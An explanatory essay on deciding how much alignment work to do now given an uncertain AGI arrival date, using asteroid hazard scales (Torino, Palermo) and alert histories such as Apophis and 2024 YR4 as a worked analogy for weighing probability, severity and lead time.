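# Weighing the probability of an AI catastrophe against its uncertain date, with asteroid hazard scales as a model

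## The decision problem: probability, severity, date and the value of acting now

Societies have to divide limited effort among disasters that may never happen. Astronomers have written rules for doing this with asteroids. They rate each possible impact by its probability and severity. On the Palermo scale, the more technical of their two scales, they also factor in the years left until the impact would occur. AI safety researchers have no such rule. Their largest worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and informed estimates differ by decades. Researchers and funders must still decide how much work to do now on alignment, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid catastrophic behaviour.

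Two asteroids show why probability alone is a poor guide. The European Space Agency's *Risk List* includes every object for which ESA has computed some chance of impact, and it had 2,203 entries on 5 November 2026. One of them, 9 to 19 metres across, had a 1 in 158 chance of hitting Earth on 10 June 2066. Another, 11 to 24 metres across, had a 1 in 425 chance of hitting on 8 November 2034. The 2066 impact was more than two and a half times as likely, yet ESA ranked it eighth and the 2034 impact second. The 2034 object is somewhat larger, which accounts for part of the difference, and its possible impact is eight years away instead of forty.

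### Risk, severity and lead time

Many definitions of risk leave out the date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Severity here means how much harm the event would do if it happened. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (2002), Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, who designed the Palermo scale for asteroid hazards, listed impact date, energy and probability as factors of roughly equal importance. They wrote that the date matters because it determines the time available to react. The interval between now (or a warning) and the event is called the lead time.

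Chesley and colleagues' most extreme example is the asteroid Eros, which has about a 5% chance of hitting Earth over the next few billion years. Multiplying that chance by the energy of the impact gives an expected energy of around ten million megatons of TNT. They still concluded that Eros is a concern for future inhabitants of Earth rather than for us.

AGI has no single lead time, because it has no single date. A planner needs an arrival distribution instead, written p(t): the probability assigned to AGI arriving in each future year t. These distributions can be very wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval running from 3 years to 100. (Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the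 rate of scientific and technological progress.)

### A three-date example

Suppose AGI arrives in 2 years with probability 20%, in 10 years with probability 40%, and in 30 years with probability 40%. Whenever it arrives, it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. This 5% is the conditional catastrophe probability, q(t). These figures are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The total risk is the sum, over all years, of the chance that AGI arrives in that year times the chance that it then goes catastrophically wrong:

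total risk = Σ p(t) × q(t)

In the example this is 0.20 × 5% + 0.40 × 5% + 0.40 × 5% = 5%. Moving all three dates back by a century leaves the total unchanged. When q(t) is the same at every date, the arrival distribution has no effect on the size of the risk, provided AGI arrives eventually. If the date matters to a planner, it must therefore be for some other reason.

The average arrival date is a poor guide to this decision. In the example, the mean is 0.20 × 2 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.40 × 30, or 16.4 years, when AGI has no chance of arriving. Someone who prepared to be ready by then would have a 60% chance of being too late. The median, 10 years, is at least a possible date, but a plan built around it fails in the two-year case and wastes most of the available time in the thirty-year case. Ord similarly complains that people who hear a single year in a published forecast treat it as a deadline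 and dismiss the forecaster when it passes.

### Why a large risk can be a poor place for extra work

The date enters through what effort can achieve. Let m(t) be the leverage of a unit of work done now: how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives in year t. Then

value of one more unit of effort now = severity × Σ p(t) × m(t)

This notation adapts a simpler version from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt considered two cases, AGI within 20 years and AGI 20 to 70 years away, and valued extra work on each as the probability of facing that problem times the probability that a marginal unit of work solves it.

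The quantities m(t) and q(t) are easy to confuse. Work cannot remove more risk than exists, so m(t) can never exceed q(t), but within that limit the two can vary quite independently. A large danger may be one that nobody can reduce, or one that so many people are already working on that another person would change little.

Cotton-Barratt's argument rests mainly on crowding. He reasons that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work put in, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. One extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will have done by the time they need the answer. Work done today therefore adds much less if AGI is thirty years off, because x will be large, than if AGI is two years off and today's workers are most of the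 people who will ever work on the problem.

In the three-date example, if people do the same amount of work every year, starting from nothing today, leverage falls in proportion to 1/t. A unit of work now then does fifteen times as much good if AGI arrives in 2 years as it does if AGI arrives in 30. But if the unit of work is training new researchers or founding a field, and it takes five years to help anybody, it is useless in the two-year case.

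| AGI arrives in | Share of total risk | Share of the value of extra work, with m(t) proportional to 1/t | The same, if the work takes five years to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 65% | 0% |
| 10 years | 40% | 26% | 75% |
| 30 years | 40% | 9% | 25% |

The two-year case accounts for a fifth of the risk in every version, but for about two thirds of the value of immediately useful work and none of the value of slow work. Even exact estimates of p(t) and q(t) would not have shown this difference.

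Cotton-Barratt tried the calculation with guesses from five to eight colleagues for each quantity. The median guesses were that early AGI was 0.22 times as likely as late AGI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three makes extra work on early AGI about 3.3 times as valuable, even though early AGI was judged much less likely. He then built a second model, in which work today attracts more work later and both efforts grow exponentially. In that model, extra work on the late problem was about 1.5 times as valuable.

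These are a few guesses from one institute in 2015, and the probabilities are badly out of date. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the result, and that the result depended heavily on the logarithm. The structure has held up better. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also separates the probability of each scenario from the impact a strategy would have in it. It disputes the common assumption that early dates always offer more leverage.

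### Ranking, budgeting and timing

People often treat three questions as one: which threat ranks highest, how much to spend on it in total, and when to spend it. Each question involves a different part of the notation.

Ranking compares threats by size, which is severity times Σ p(t) × q(t), perhaps adjusted for the date. Astronomers built the Palermo scale for this purpose, to help specialists judge how much telescope time and computing each possible impact on a long list deserved. Because a ranking by size leaves out leverage, it can lead to poor spending decisions. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated a manager with a fixed budget and a set of risks to reduce. Simple formulas such as probability times impact achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the best allocation. An index of risk reduction per unit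 of cost achieved 98–100%, except with very small budgets. Cox had chosen conditions that favoured the simple formulas, with independent risks and evenly spread values, so an unfair test is unlikely to explain the gap.

Working down a list from the top, even one ordered by benefit per unit of cost, fails to maximise benefits when the results of different activities are uncertain and correlated (Cox, 2009, *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*). Two alignment projects that both depend on AGI resembling today's language models would tend to succeed or fail together. A planner who funds both because both score well gets less protection than the scores suggest, and might do better to replace one with a lower-scoring project that rests on a different assumption.

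Setting the total budget means comparing safety with everything else that money can buy, so severity has to be measured in the same units as ordinary welfare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes this comparison by calculating how much a benevolent planner would pay to remove the risk completely, assuming that nobody can halt AI development. Even if the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the bottom of the range among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. This figure does not show how much risk a real research budget would remove, which depends on m(t). It also does not show whether early spending is better than late spending, because the paper assumes that the planner pays the same fraction every year.

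Deciding when to act means comparing a unit of effort today with a unit later. If severity is the same at every date, it multiplies both sides and drops out, so two people who disagree greatly about how bad a catastrophe would be can still agree on a schedule. The schedule depends on how leverage changes with waiting. In the three-date example, a funder who delays a unit of immediately useful work by three years loses all its value in the two-year case, which is 65% of the expected value. In return, the funder may learn more about what AGI will look like and aim the work better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* treats the schedule as a separate problem and concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also distinguishes its work on timing from economic growth models,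 which trade safety against consumption.

The answers can differ greatly. An asteroid may rank first on the risk list yet need only a few nights of telescope time. A threat may justify a vast total budget but very little spending this year, if the useful work depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

### A known date and an unknown one

Astronomers know the day on which a tracked asteroid might hit Earth, but not whether it will. *Global Asteroid Risk Analysis* (2014) explains that observations usually determine the shape of an asteroid's orbit well, but its position along that orbit less well. If the orbit crosses Earth's path, Earth passes the crossing point at a predictable time each year, but astronomers are unsure whether the asteroid will be there at the same time.

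Software turns this uncertainty into a list of possible impact dates. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley, 2021) describes Sentry-II, a NASA system that generates 10,000 imaginary asteroids, each on an orbit compatible with the observations, and simulates their motion over 100 years. It then groups their close approaches by date and searches each group for orbits that end in a collision. Each set of colliding orbits corresponds to a particular date, and one asteroid can have several such dates. For example, ESA gives the object with the 1 in 158 chance of impact in June 2066 a 1 in 65 chance over all its possible impacts between 2053 and 2126.

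An asteroid can also have several possible impact dates, but they only loosely resemble an arrival distribution, because each is a particular day and most of the probability (64 parts in 65 here) lies on no impact at all. Further observation also tends to settle whether the asteroid will hit. Astronomers first reported asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, with a possible impact on 22 December 2032. The impact probability rose past 1%, the level at which NASA notifies other agencies, then fell as new measurements came in during early 2025, while the possible impact date stayed the same.

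With AGI, both the arrival date and the consequences are uncertain. Watching and waiting is also less useful than it is with asteroids. Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to clear until events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. There may be no distinct moment of arrival. Ord compares it to hikers climbing into a cloud, who notice the haze thickening but cannot say at which step they entered. According to a February 2026 piece in *Nature*, existing AI already counted as AGI; Ord would set the bar higher, but agrees that the point is debatable.

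## How the Torino and Palermo scales treat probability, severity and time

Astronomers rate possible asteroid impacts on two scales. The Torino scale is meant for the public and uses whole numbers from 0 to 10. The Palermo scale is meant for specialists and is continuous, and nearly all its values in practice are negative. Both combine the probability of an impact with its energy, which stands in for severity. The Palermo formula also includes the date of the impact, which has no effect on the Torino level.

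### The Torino scale

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, was working on a numerical hazard index by 1992. The idea took hold only in 1999, after he presented a new version at a workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian), according to Rayl (2005) in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*. In his founding paper, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel recommends that astronomers report the level "inseparably with the date of close encounter", because the date conveys how urgent the matter is. He also concedes that no single number can capture the whole problem perfectly.

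Astronomers find an asteroid's level on the Torino scale by plotting its impact probability against the energy it would release, in megatons of TNT, and seeing which region of the chart contains the point. The table below combines these regions with the advice on NASA's web page *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*.

| Level | Chance of impact | Damage if it hits | Advice to public and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
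| 0 | Effectively zero, or any chance if the energy is under 1 megaton | Any, or slight | None |
| 1 | Very low | Localised or worse | No cause for attention |
| 2 | Low, under 1% | Localised or worse | No cause for attention |
| 3 | 1–99% | Localised (1–100 megatons) | Pay attention if under 10 years away |
| 4 | 1–99% | Regional (over 100 megatons) | Pay attention if under 10 years away |
| 5 | 1–99%, and higher than level 4 at the same energy | Regional | Governments may need to plan if under 10 years away |
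| 6 | Under 1% | Global (over 100,000 megatons) | Governments may need to plan if under 30 years away |
| 7 | 1–99% | Global | International planning if this century |
| 8, 9, 10 | 99% or more | Localised, regional, global | No date given |

No asteroid has gone above level 4, which Apophis held for a few days in 2004. The 1-megaton cut-off means some harmful impacts score 0. The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 released about half a megaton and injured around 1,500 people, and it would have scored 0 even if astronomers had been certain it would hit.

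A higher level does not always mean a greater danger. *Scaling Surprise in the Southern Skies*, a blog post from early 2025, points out that an asteroid big enough to kill most life is a 7 if it has a 98% chance of hitting, while a 25-metre asteroid with a 99% chance is an 8. Small changes in probability can also produce large jumps in level. For an impact of a million megatons, a probability of about 1 in 460 separates level 2, which gives the public no cause for attention, from level 6, which may justify government planning.

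Most of the early complaints were about the wording. The original description of level 1 was "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers meant that somebody should keep tracking the object, but Binzel told Rayl that the public took it to mean scientists were finding out "if we're going to die". Level 1 ratings are in fact routine. Stahl (2025), in *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, counts up to six such asteroids a year since 2002, all of which later dropped to 0. In April 2005, astronomers publicised new wording that calls level 1 a routine discovery and changes levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". Binzel said in MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* that the calculations stayed exactly the same.

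The revision made the advice depend on the impact date, but the level still doesn't depend on it. Chesley and colleagues had complained in 2002 that similar impacts received the same level "whether the impact is in 90 days or 90 years". The descriptions of levels 3 and 4 now recommend public attention only for the nearer one. The cut-offs also lengthen with severity, from a decade for regional damage to three decades or a century for a global catastrophe. This would make sense if a larger asteroid took longer to deflect. Binzel offered the cut-offs only as suggestions.

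### Deriving the Palermo scale

Chesley and colleagues wanted a scale that software could apply to hundreds of possible impacts, including the many that score 0 on the Torino scale. They presented theirs at a conference in Palermo in 2001. Its central ratio was not new, and Binzel had already suggested it for professional use.

The calculation starts with the expected energy of an impact, its probability P times its energy E. A 1% chance of a 10-megaton impact has an expected energy of 0.1 megatons. This figure describes the threat from one event and does not depend on the event's date.

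The next step compares the event with the impacts that Earth should expect anyway. The background frequency, fB, is the average number of impacts per year, from all asteroids and comets, with at least energy E. Chesley and colleagues fitted a simple curve to published estimates that relied largely on craters on the Moon:

fB = 0.03 × E^(−0.8) per year, with E in megatons

On this curve an impact of at least 1 megaton happens about once in 33 years, one of at least 10 megatons once in 210 years, and one of at least 100,000 megatons once in 330,000 years. Multiplying fB by ΔT, the number of years until the possible impact, gives the number of comparable impacts to expect in the meantime. The normalised risk R is the probability of the event divided by that number, and the Palermo value is its logarithm:

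R = P / (fB × ΔT)

Palermo value = log10 R

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since R ranged from less than one part in a hundred billion to more than a tenth among the cases known in 2002. Each whole unit on the scale represents a tenfold change in R.

R is also a ratio of energies. Impacts of between about 5.4 and 18.7 megatons deliver an average of 0.048 megatons a year to Earth. The 1% chance above has an expected energy of 0.1 megatons, which is 2.1 times that yearly average. Comparing probabilities gives the same answer, because 1% is 2.1 times the yearly chance of a 10-megaton impact. Chesley and colleagues chose the width of the energy band so that the two calculations would agree. A wider band would have given lower scores.

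| Time until a 10-megaton impact with 1% probability | Comparable impacts expected by then | R | Palermo value | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.001 | 8.5 | +0.93 | 3 |
| 1 year | 0.005 | 2.1 | +0.32 | 3 |
| 10 years | 0.048 | 0.21 | −0.68 | 3 |
| 40 years | 0.19 | 0.053 | −1.28 | 3 |
| 90 years | 0.43 | 0.023 | −1.63 | 3 |

The expected energy is 0.1 megatons in every row. The formula also helps to explain why ESA ranked an asteroid that might hit in 2034 above one that was more likely to hit, but in 2066. The second asteroid's higher probability raises its score by 0.43 units relative to the first, but its later date lowers it by 0.69, and its smaller size lowers it further.

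### How severity enters the score

Energy raises the Palermo value only because more energetic impacts are rarer. R is proportional to P × E^0.8, so a thousandfold increase in energy offsets a 250-fold fall in probability. The same increase would offset a thousandfold fall if impacts were ranked by expected energy, but it offsets only a hundredfold fall along the sloping boundaries between Torino levels. Chesley and colleagues criticised the Torino scale for playing down the largest impacts in this way.

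The exponent of 0.8 comes from how often rocks of different sizes hit planets, not from a study of deaths or economic losses. Neither scale calculates consequences, as *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) notes, although the same impact would do far more damage near a large city than in a desert.

The same score can therefore describe very different threats. For an impact 50 years away, a Palermo value of 0 could mean a 24% chance of a 10-megaton impact, which might destroy a city, or a 0.015% chance of a 100,000-megaton impact, which might endanger civilisation. Each is exactly as likely as a background impact of at least that size over the same 50 years. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes an event at 0 as essentially "as expected", and one with a positive value as extraordinary.

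### The bands, and several dates at once

NASA's page *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* divides the scale at −2 and 0. An event at −2 is 1% as likely as the background. Values below −2 indicate "no likely consequences", values between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring, and positive values generally merit some concern.

Chesley and colleagues based these thresholds on 23 asteroids, including most of those with possible impacts at the time, and on their judgment of which had deserved attention. They left the band from −5 to −3 to professionals, partly because several such cases turned up every year, too many for the public to worry about. None of the 23 had reached 0 on the Palermo scale. For impacts a few decades away, they offered −2 as a rough guide to where the Torino level rises above 0. Two exceptions show the effect of the date. Asteroid 2001 PM9 had a 1 in 590,000 chance of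 hitting in 2005, then four years away, and scored −1.49 on the Palermo scale but 0 on the Torino scale. Asteroid 1994 WR12 had a much higher chance, 1 in 6,250, but not until 2074, and scored −2.66 on the Palermo scale and 1 on the Torino scale.

Small differences between Palermo scores mean little. Chesley and colleagues warned that the calculated probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though usually by much less, and a tenfold error moves the score by one unit. Astronomers usually infer an asteroid's mass from its brightness. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of about two, which can move the score by a quarter of a unit. The background frequency is also uncertain. Brown and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2002 that 10-megaton impacts happen about once in a thousand years. Using their figure instead of once in 210 years would raise the score of every 10-megaton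 event by almost 0.7.

For an asteroid with several possible impact dates, astronomers calculate R for each date using that date's ΔT, add the results, and take the logarithm of the total. Two possible impacts at −2 on the Palermo scale therefore combine to −1.7, not −4. In late 2001, for example, asteroid 2001 VK5 had eight notable possible impacts between 2011 and 2045. The 2011 impact alone scored −0.62, and all eight together scored −0.52. The 2011 impact made up 63% of the total probability but 80% of the total R because it was the earliest. Further observations ruled out all eight.

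### The Eros test

Chesley and colleagues tested their scale on the asteroid Eros. Simulations of its orbit suggested a chance of roughly one in a million that it would hit Earth about a million years from now. The impact would release about 160 million megatons, so its expected energy is 160 megatons, about 25 times that of the highest-scoring asteroid in their table. Eros's Palermo value is −3.9.

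The score is low because the denominator is large. Over a million years, the background formula gives about a 0.8% chance of an impact at least as large from some other object, 8,000 times the chance from Eros. Even the 5% chance over billions of years scores −2.2, below the band for careful monitoring.

Without the division by time, Eros would top any list. *Scaling Surprise in the Southern Skies* proposes replacing the Torino levels with steps of expected energy, from level 1 at 0.01 megatons to level 10 at ten million. This would remove the odd jumps between levels. But the 5% chance of an Eros impact would score 10, so astronomers would need a separate rule to keep an event billions of years away from triggering the highest alarm.

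### Does dividing by time measure urgency?

Chesley and colleagues wrote that the Palermo scale "reflects the urgency of the situation in a natural way". It does so in one respect, because if the probability and energy stay the same, the value rises by 0.3 each time the remaining years halve. An unresolved threat therefore gradually moves up the list.

But the reason it climbs has little to do with the time people need to respond. If astronomers discovered that background impacts were ten times rarer than they had thought, every Palermo value would rise by one unit. The 10-megaton impact 10 years away would go from −0.68 to +0.32, the same value it would have had at one year under the old background rate. If background impacts turned out to be ten times more common, every value would fall by one unit, and each asteroid would look less pressing even though the solar system was more dangerous.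 These shifts are appropriate for R, which measures how unusual an event is, but not for a measure of urgency.

Dividing by ΔT is also different from discounting. An economist who discounts future harm at 3% a year reduces it by the same proportion for each extra year of delay. Dividing by ΔT halves the score between the first year and the second, but reduces it by only about 2% between the fortieth and the forty-first. At the 3% rate, a harm 40 years away counts for about 32% as much as one a year away, compared with 2.5% under the Palermo formula. At 400 years the order reverses, as discounting leaves less than a hundred-thousandth and the Palermo formula leaves a four-hundredth. A planner who cares equally about people at every date might reject discounting and still find the Palermo value useful, since it doesn't assume that later deaths matter less.

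The formula also leaves out how long prevention takes. If deflecting an asteroid took ten years, and two equally energetic and equally likely impacts were 2 and 11 years away, only the later one could still be prevented, and only if work started within a year. The nearer one would nevertheless score 0.74 higher. A planner who chose a deflection mission by score would therefore pick the one that could not succeed, though the high score may be a good reason to plan an evacuation.

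The Palermo formula resembles the three-date AGI example only by coincidence. Its 1/ΔT reflects the steady arrival of other asteroids. In the AGI example, the value of immediately useful work fell in proportion to 1/t because more researchers would have time to join in if AGI came later.

Brian Marsden, then at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, thought the Torino scale fatally flawed because it ignored how uncertain the orbits were. He proposed a "Purgatorio Ratio", the length of time astronomers have tracked an object divided by the time until its first possible impact. Adler (2005), in *Impact risk scale revised*, quotes him as saying that an event with a ratio below 0.01 is "of no conceivable interest". For a possible impact 40 years away, that would mean ignoring the object until astronomers had tracked it for about five months. A nearer impact date raises both Marsden's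 ratio and the Palermo value, but it raises Marsden's because orbits can be extrapolated more reliably over a shorter time.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes a warning system for natural hazards that treats urgency explicitly. Forecasters use a separate grid of severity and certainty for each stage of the hazard's approach. At the longest lead times, every cell carries the lowest warning. In the paper's example, the warning for a given cell either stays the same or rises as the hazard gets closer. The designers choose when to switch grids, so they could base the timing on how long an evacuation takes. Since 2005, the Torino levels have come with a rough version of such a rule, in the form of advice that depends on how soon the impact could happen. In this respect, the Torino scale is closer to a measure of urgency than the more technical Palermo scale.

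### What the Palermo scale is for

Chesley and colleagues designed the Palermo scale to allot observing and computing time, not to choose missions or set budgets. It suits that narrower purpose because it measures how unusual an event is, so astronomers can postpone work on events that barely add to the background risk and look again at those that stand out.

*The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues, 2024) explains that ESA orders its risk list by Palermo value, which lets the agency compare asteroids that differ widely in size, impact probability and date. In April 2024 the top entry was 2023 VD3, an asteroid 11 to 24 metres across with a 1 in 387 chance of hitting Earth in 2034. Next came 1979 XB, which is 400 to 900 metres across and had a 1 in 4.27 million chance of hitting in 2056. Their Palermo values for those dates were −2.64 and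 −2.84. The two older monitoring systems, in Pisa and at NASA, had an agreement to check each other's results whenever a value exceeded −2.

Even for this purpose, the score leaves out whether more observation would help. Nine of the 23 asteroids in the 2002 study were lost, meaning astronomers no longer knew where to point a telescope. One of the nine was 1994 WR12, the only noteworthy hazard that astronomers could not yet rule out. Two others would probably be recoverable only when they next came close to Earth, in 2012 and 2013. More telescope time in 2002 would have achieved little for any of the nine, however high they ranked.

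The Palermo scale also can't be used to decide which orbits to search for possible impacts, because its value can only be calculated after the search. ESA therefore chooses orbits using another score, based on how near the orbit comes to Earth's and how uncertain the asteroid's position along it is. Observers can filter the risk list on ESA's website for objects currently bright enough to see, to check whether looking would help before they act on the ranking.

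## What asteroid alerts, missions and exercises show about lead time

Only two asteroids have risen above level 2 on the Torino scale, Apophis in 2004 and 2024 YR4 in 2025. Both times the estimated chance of an impact climbed to about 3%, then fell to almost zero once astronomers had better measurements. Waiting for those measurements did no harm because both asteroids were going to miss. If one had been on course to hit, waiting could have made it harder to deflect, because the push needed grows as the impact date approaches and a spacecraft takes years to build.

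### Apophis

Three astronomers at Kitt Peak in Arizona discovered Apophis on 19 June 2004. Six months later, new observations pointed to a possible collision on 13 April 2029. On 23 December NASA put the chance at about 1 in 233, enough for level 2 on the Torino scale. Later that day it raised the estimate to 1 in 62 and the level to 4. By 27 December the estimate was 1 in 37, or 2.7%, and Apophis scored 1.10 on the Palermo scale, the highest value any asteroid has had. An impact in 2029 therefore looked more than 12 times as likely as a background impact of at least that size by the same date.

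The alert ended the same day. Astronomers found Apophis in archived Spacewatch images taken three months before its discovery (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). The older images extended the record of its motion from 190 days to 287, enough to rule out the 2029 impact.

Smaller risks from Apophis remained for years. In 2029 it will pass about 31,600 km above the Earth's surface, and the planet's gravity will bend its orbit. Astronomers worried about a "keyhole", a region of space less than a kilometre wide. If Apophis passed through it, the new orbit would bring it back to hit the Earth exactly seven years later. The chance of this was 1 in 5,560 in August 2005, 1 in 45,000 a year later, and about 7 in a billion by 2013. NASA took Apophis off its risk list in February 2021, after ruling out any impact for a century.

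### 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth, when it was already moving away and growing fainter. The monitoring systems at NASA, ESA and Pisa soon listed a possible impact on 22 December 2032. NASA's later estimates were as follows.

| Date in 2025 | Best estimate of miss distance | Uncertainty (three standard deviations) | Chance of impact | Torino | Palermo |
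|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 2,299,000 km | ± 9,550,000 km | 0.14% | 1 | −1.53 |
| 27 January | 7,000 km | ± 1,605,000 km | 1.2% | 3 | −0.57 |
| 18 February | 123,000 km | ± 458,000 km | 3.1% | 3 | −0.18 |
| 19 February | 199,000 km | ± 379,000 km | 1.5% | 3 | −0.51 |
| 20 February | 241,000 km | ± 291,000 km | 0.27% | 1 | −1.23 |
| 23 February | 268,000 km | ± 207,000 km | 0.004% | 0 | −3.08 |

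On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, issued its first official impact notification. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3% and named the regions at risk, including northern South America and Africa. Astronomers then thought the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across. NASA's calculations implied that an impact would cause an explosion of about 7.7 megatons.

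By then only telescopes with mirrors of about two metres or more could usefully track the asteroid. A full moon stopped observations for about a week in February, and when they resumed, astronomers needed some of the largest telescopes on Earth. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that ESA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 2.8% on 18 February, and that the next day's observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it. IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) on 24 February. Micheli and colleagues report that 63 observing stations contributed 504 observations over less than six months.

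Apophis and 2024 YR4 reached similar impact probabilities but very different Palermo scores. Apophis was far larger, which raised its score by about 1.8 units relative to 2024 YR4. Its possible impact was 24 years away instead of eight, which lowered its score by only about half a unit.

### Why the probability rises before it falls

Because the main uncertainty is how far along its orbit an asteroid will be, its possible positions on a given day form a long, thin line. If the Earth lies on that line, the chance of impact is roughly the share of the line that the Earth covers, with more weight on positions near the middle. New observations shorten the line. While the Earth is still on it, the Earth covers a larger share and the probability rises. Once the line shrinks enough to leave the Earth outside, the probability falls to nearly zero.

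A bell curve captures most of this. Let d be the best estimate of the miss distance, σ the standard deviation of that estimate (a third of the uncertainty in the table), and w the width of the Earth as a target:

chance of impact ≈ w / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/2σ²)

For 2024 YR4, w is about 16,800 km, which is wider than the Earth because gravity pulls in some objects that would otherwise narrowly miss. The figures for 18 February give an impact probability of 3.2%, compared with NASA's 3.1%, and those for 23 February give 0.005%, compared with NASA's 0.004%. Over those five days σ fell by a little more than half, but the Earth went from less than one standard deviation from the best estimate to almost four.

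If d stays fixed while σ shrinks, the chance of impact rises until σ equals d and then falls. The peak is therefore higher for an asteroid that will miss narrowly than for one that will miss widely. Astronomers saw this pattern again in a 2021 exercise, when they ignored all earlier observations of Apophis and treated it as a new discovery. The estimated chance of a 2029 impact reached 16% before it dropped to zero.

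Small rises in an asteroid's estimated impact probability are common, but large rises must be rare. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss, and no more than about 3 in 100 of those that start at 0.1%, as 2024 YR4 did, will ever reach 3%. A rising estimate is no reason to expect a further rise, because today's estimate already includes everything astronomers know and is therefore the best guess at tomorrow's.

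### What more observation can buy

After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2032, it could still hit the Moon on the same day. NASA put the chance of this at 1.7% in late February 2025. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, a June 2025 study, simulated the asteroid's possible orbits and found that 4.1% of them hit the Moon. NASA's estimate was by then 4.3%. The Torino and Palermo scales rate only impacts on the Earth, so 2024 YR4 stayed at Torino level 0 even as the estimated chance of a lunar impact rose. But *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* warns that debris from the Moon could have raised the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times the normal level for a few days.

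Two observations by the James Webb Space Telescope, on 18 and 26 February 2026, ruled out a collision between asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Moon in 2032. Julien de Wit of MIT and his colleagues report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) that the uncertainty in one key measure of the 2032 approach fell from 23,000 km to 720 km. The asteroid will miss the centre of the Moon by about 22,900 km. The new orbit also removed a slim chance of an Earth impact in 2047. NASA (2026) stressed that the asteroid's path had not changed, only the knowledge of it. By September the asteroid's estimated diameter was about 61 metres, and Farnocchia (2026) reported in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that it could not hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

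Observations with the Webb telescope ruled out a Moon impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 two years before it would have become bright enough for ground telescopes, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). De Wit's team also considered a 10-metre asteroid on the same path. Webb could have been used to rule out an Earth impact before it passed out of view, but ground telescopes could not.

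Using old images requires no new observations, but finding a useful one takes luck. Astronomers searched archives for 2024 YR4, as they had for Apophis. They also worked out where the asteroid would have been in 2016 if it were going to hit the Earth in 2032, and checked whether it was there. A survey in Arizona had photographed that patch of sky on 2 September 2016. Nobody could find the asteroid in the images, but it would have been almost too faint to see, so Micheli and colleagues could not count its absence as proof of a miss.

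An alert's length depends heavily on when astronomers can next observe the asteroid. The Apophis scare lasted days and the one over 2024 YR4 lasted weeks. Asteroid 2007 VK184 got a Torino rating of 1 from observations that ended in January 2008, and astronomers could not dismiss the threat until they found the asteroid again in March 2014.

Ground telescopes last detected 2024 YR4 on 23 March 2025 and would not have another opportunity until July 2028. If the Earth had still been at risk in the spring of 2025 and the Webb telescope had not been available, governments would have had to wait more than three years for a better estimate of the odds, leaving them less than four and a half years to act.

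### Rules that keep size, probability and date apart

The agencies that respond to these alerts don't use a combined score to decide what to do. IAWN issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that might send a spacecraft. In February 2017 SMPAG agreed on three thresholds. Its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* states them and gives reasons for each.

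| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Governments begin preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

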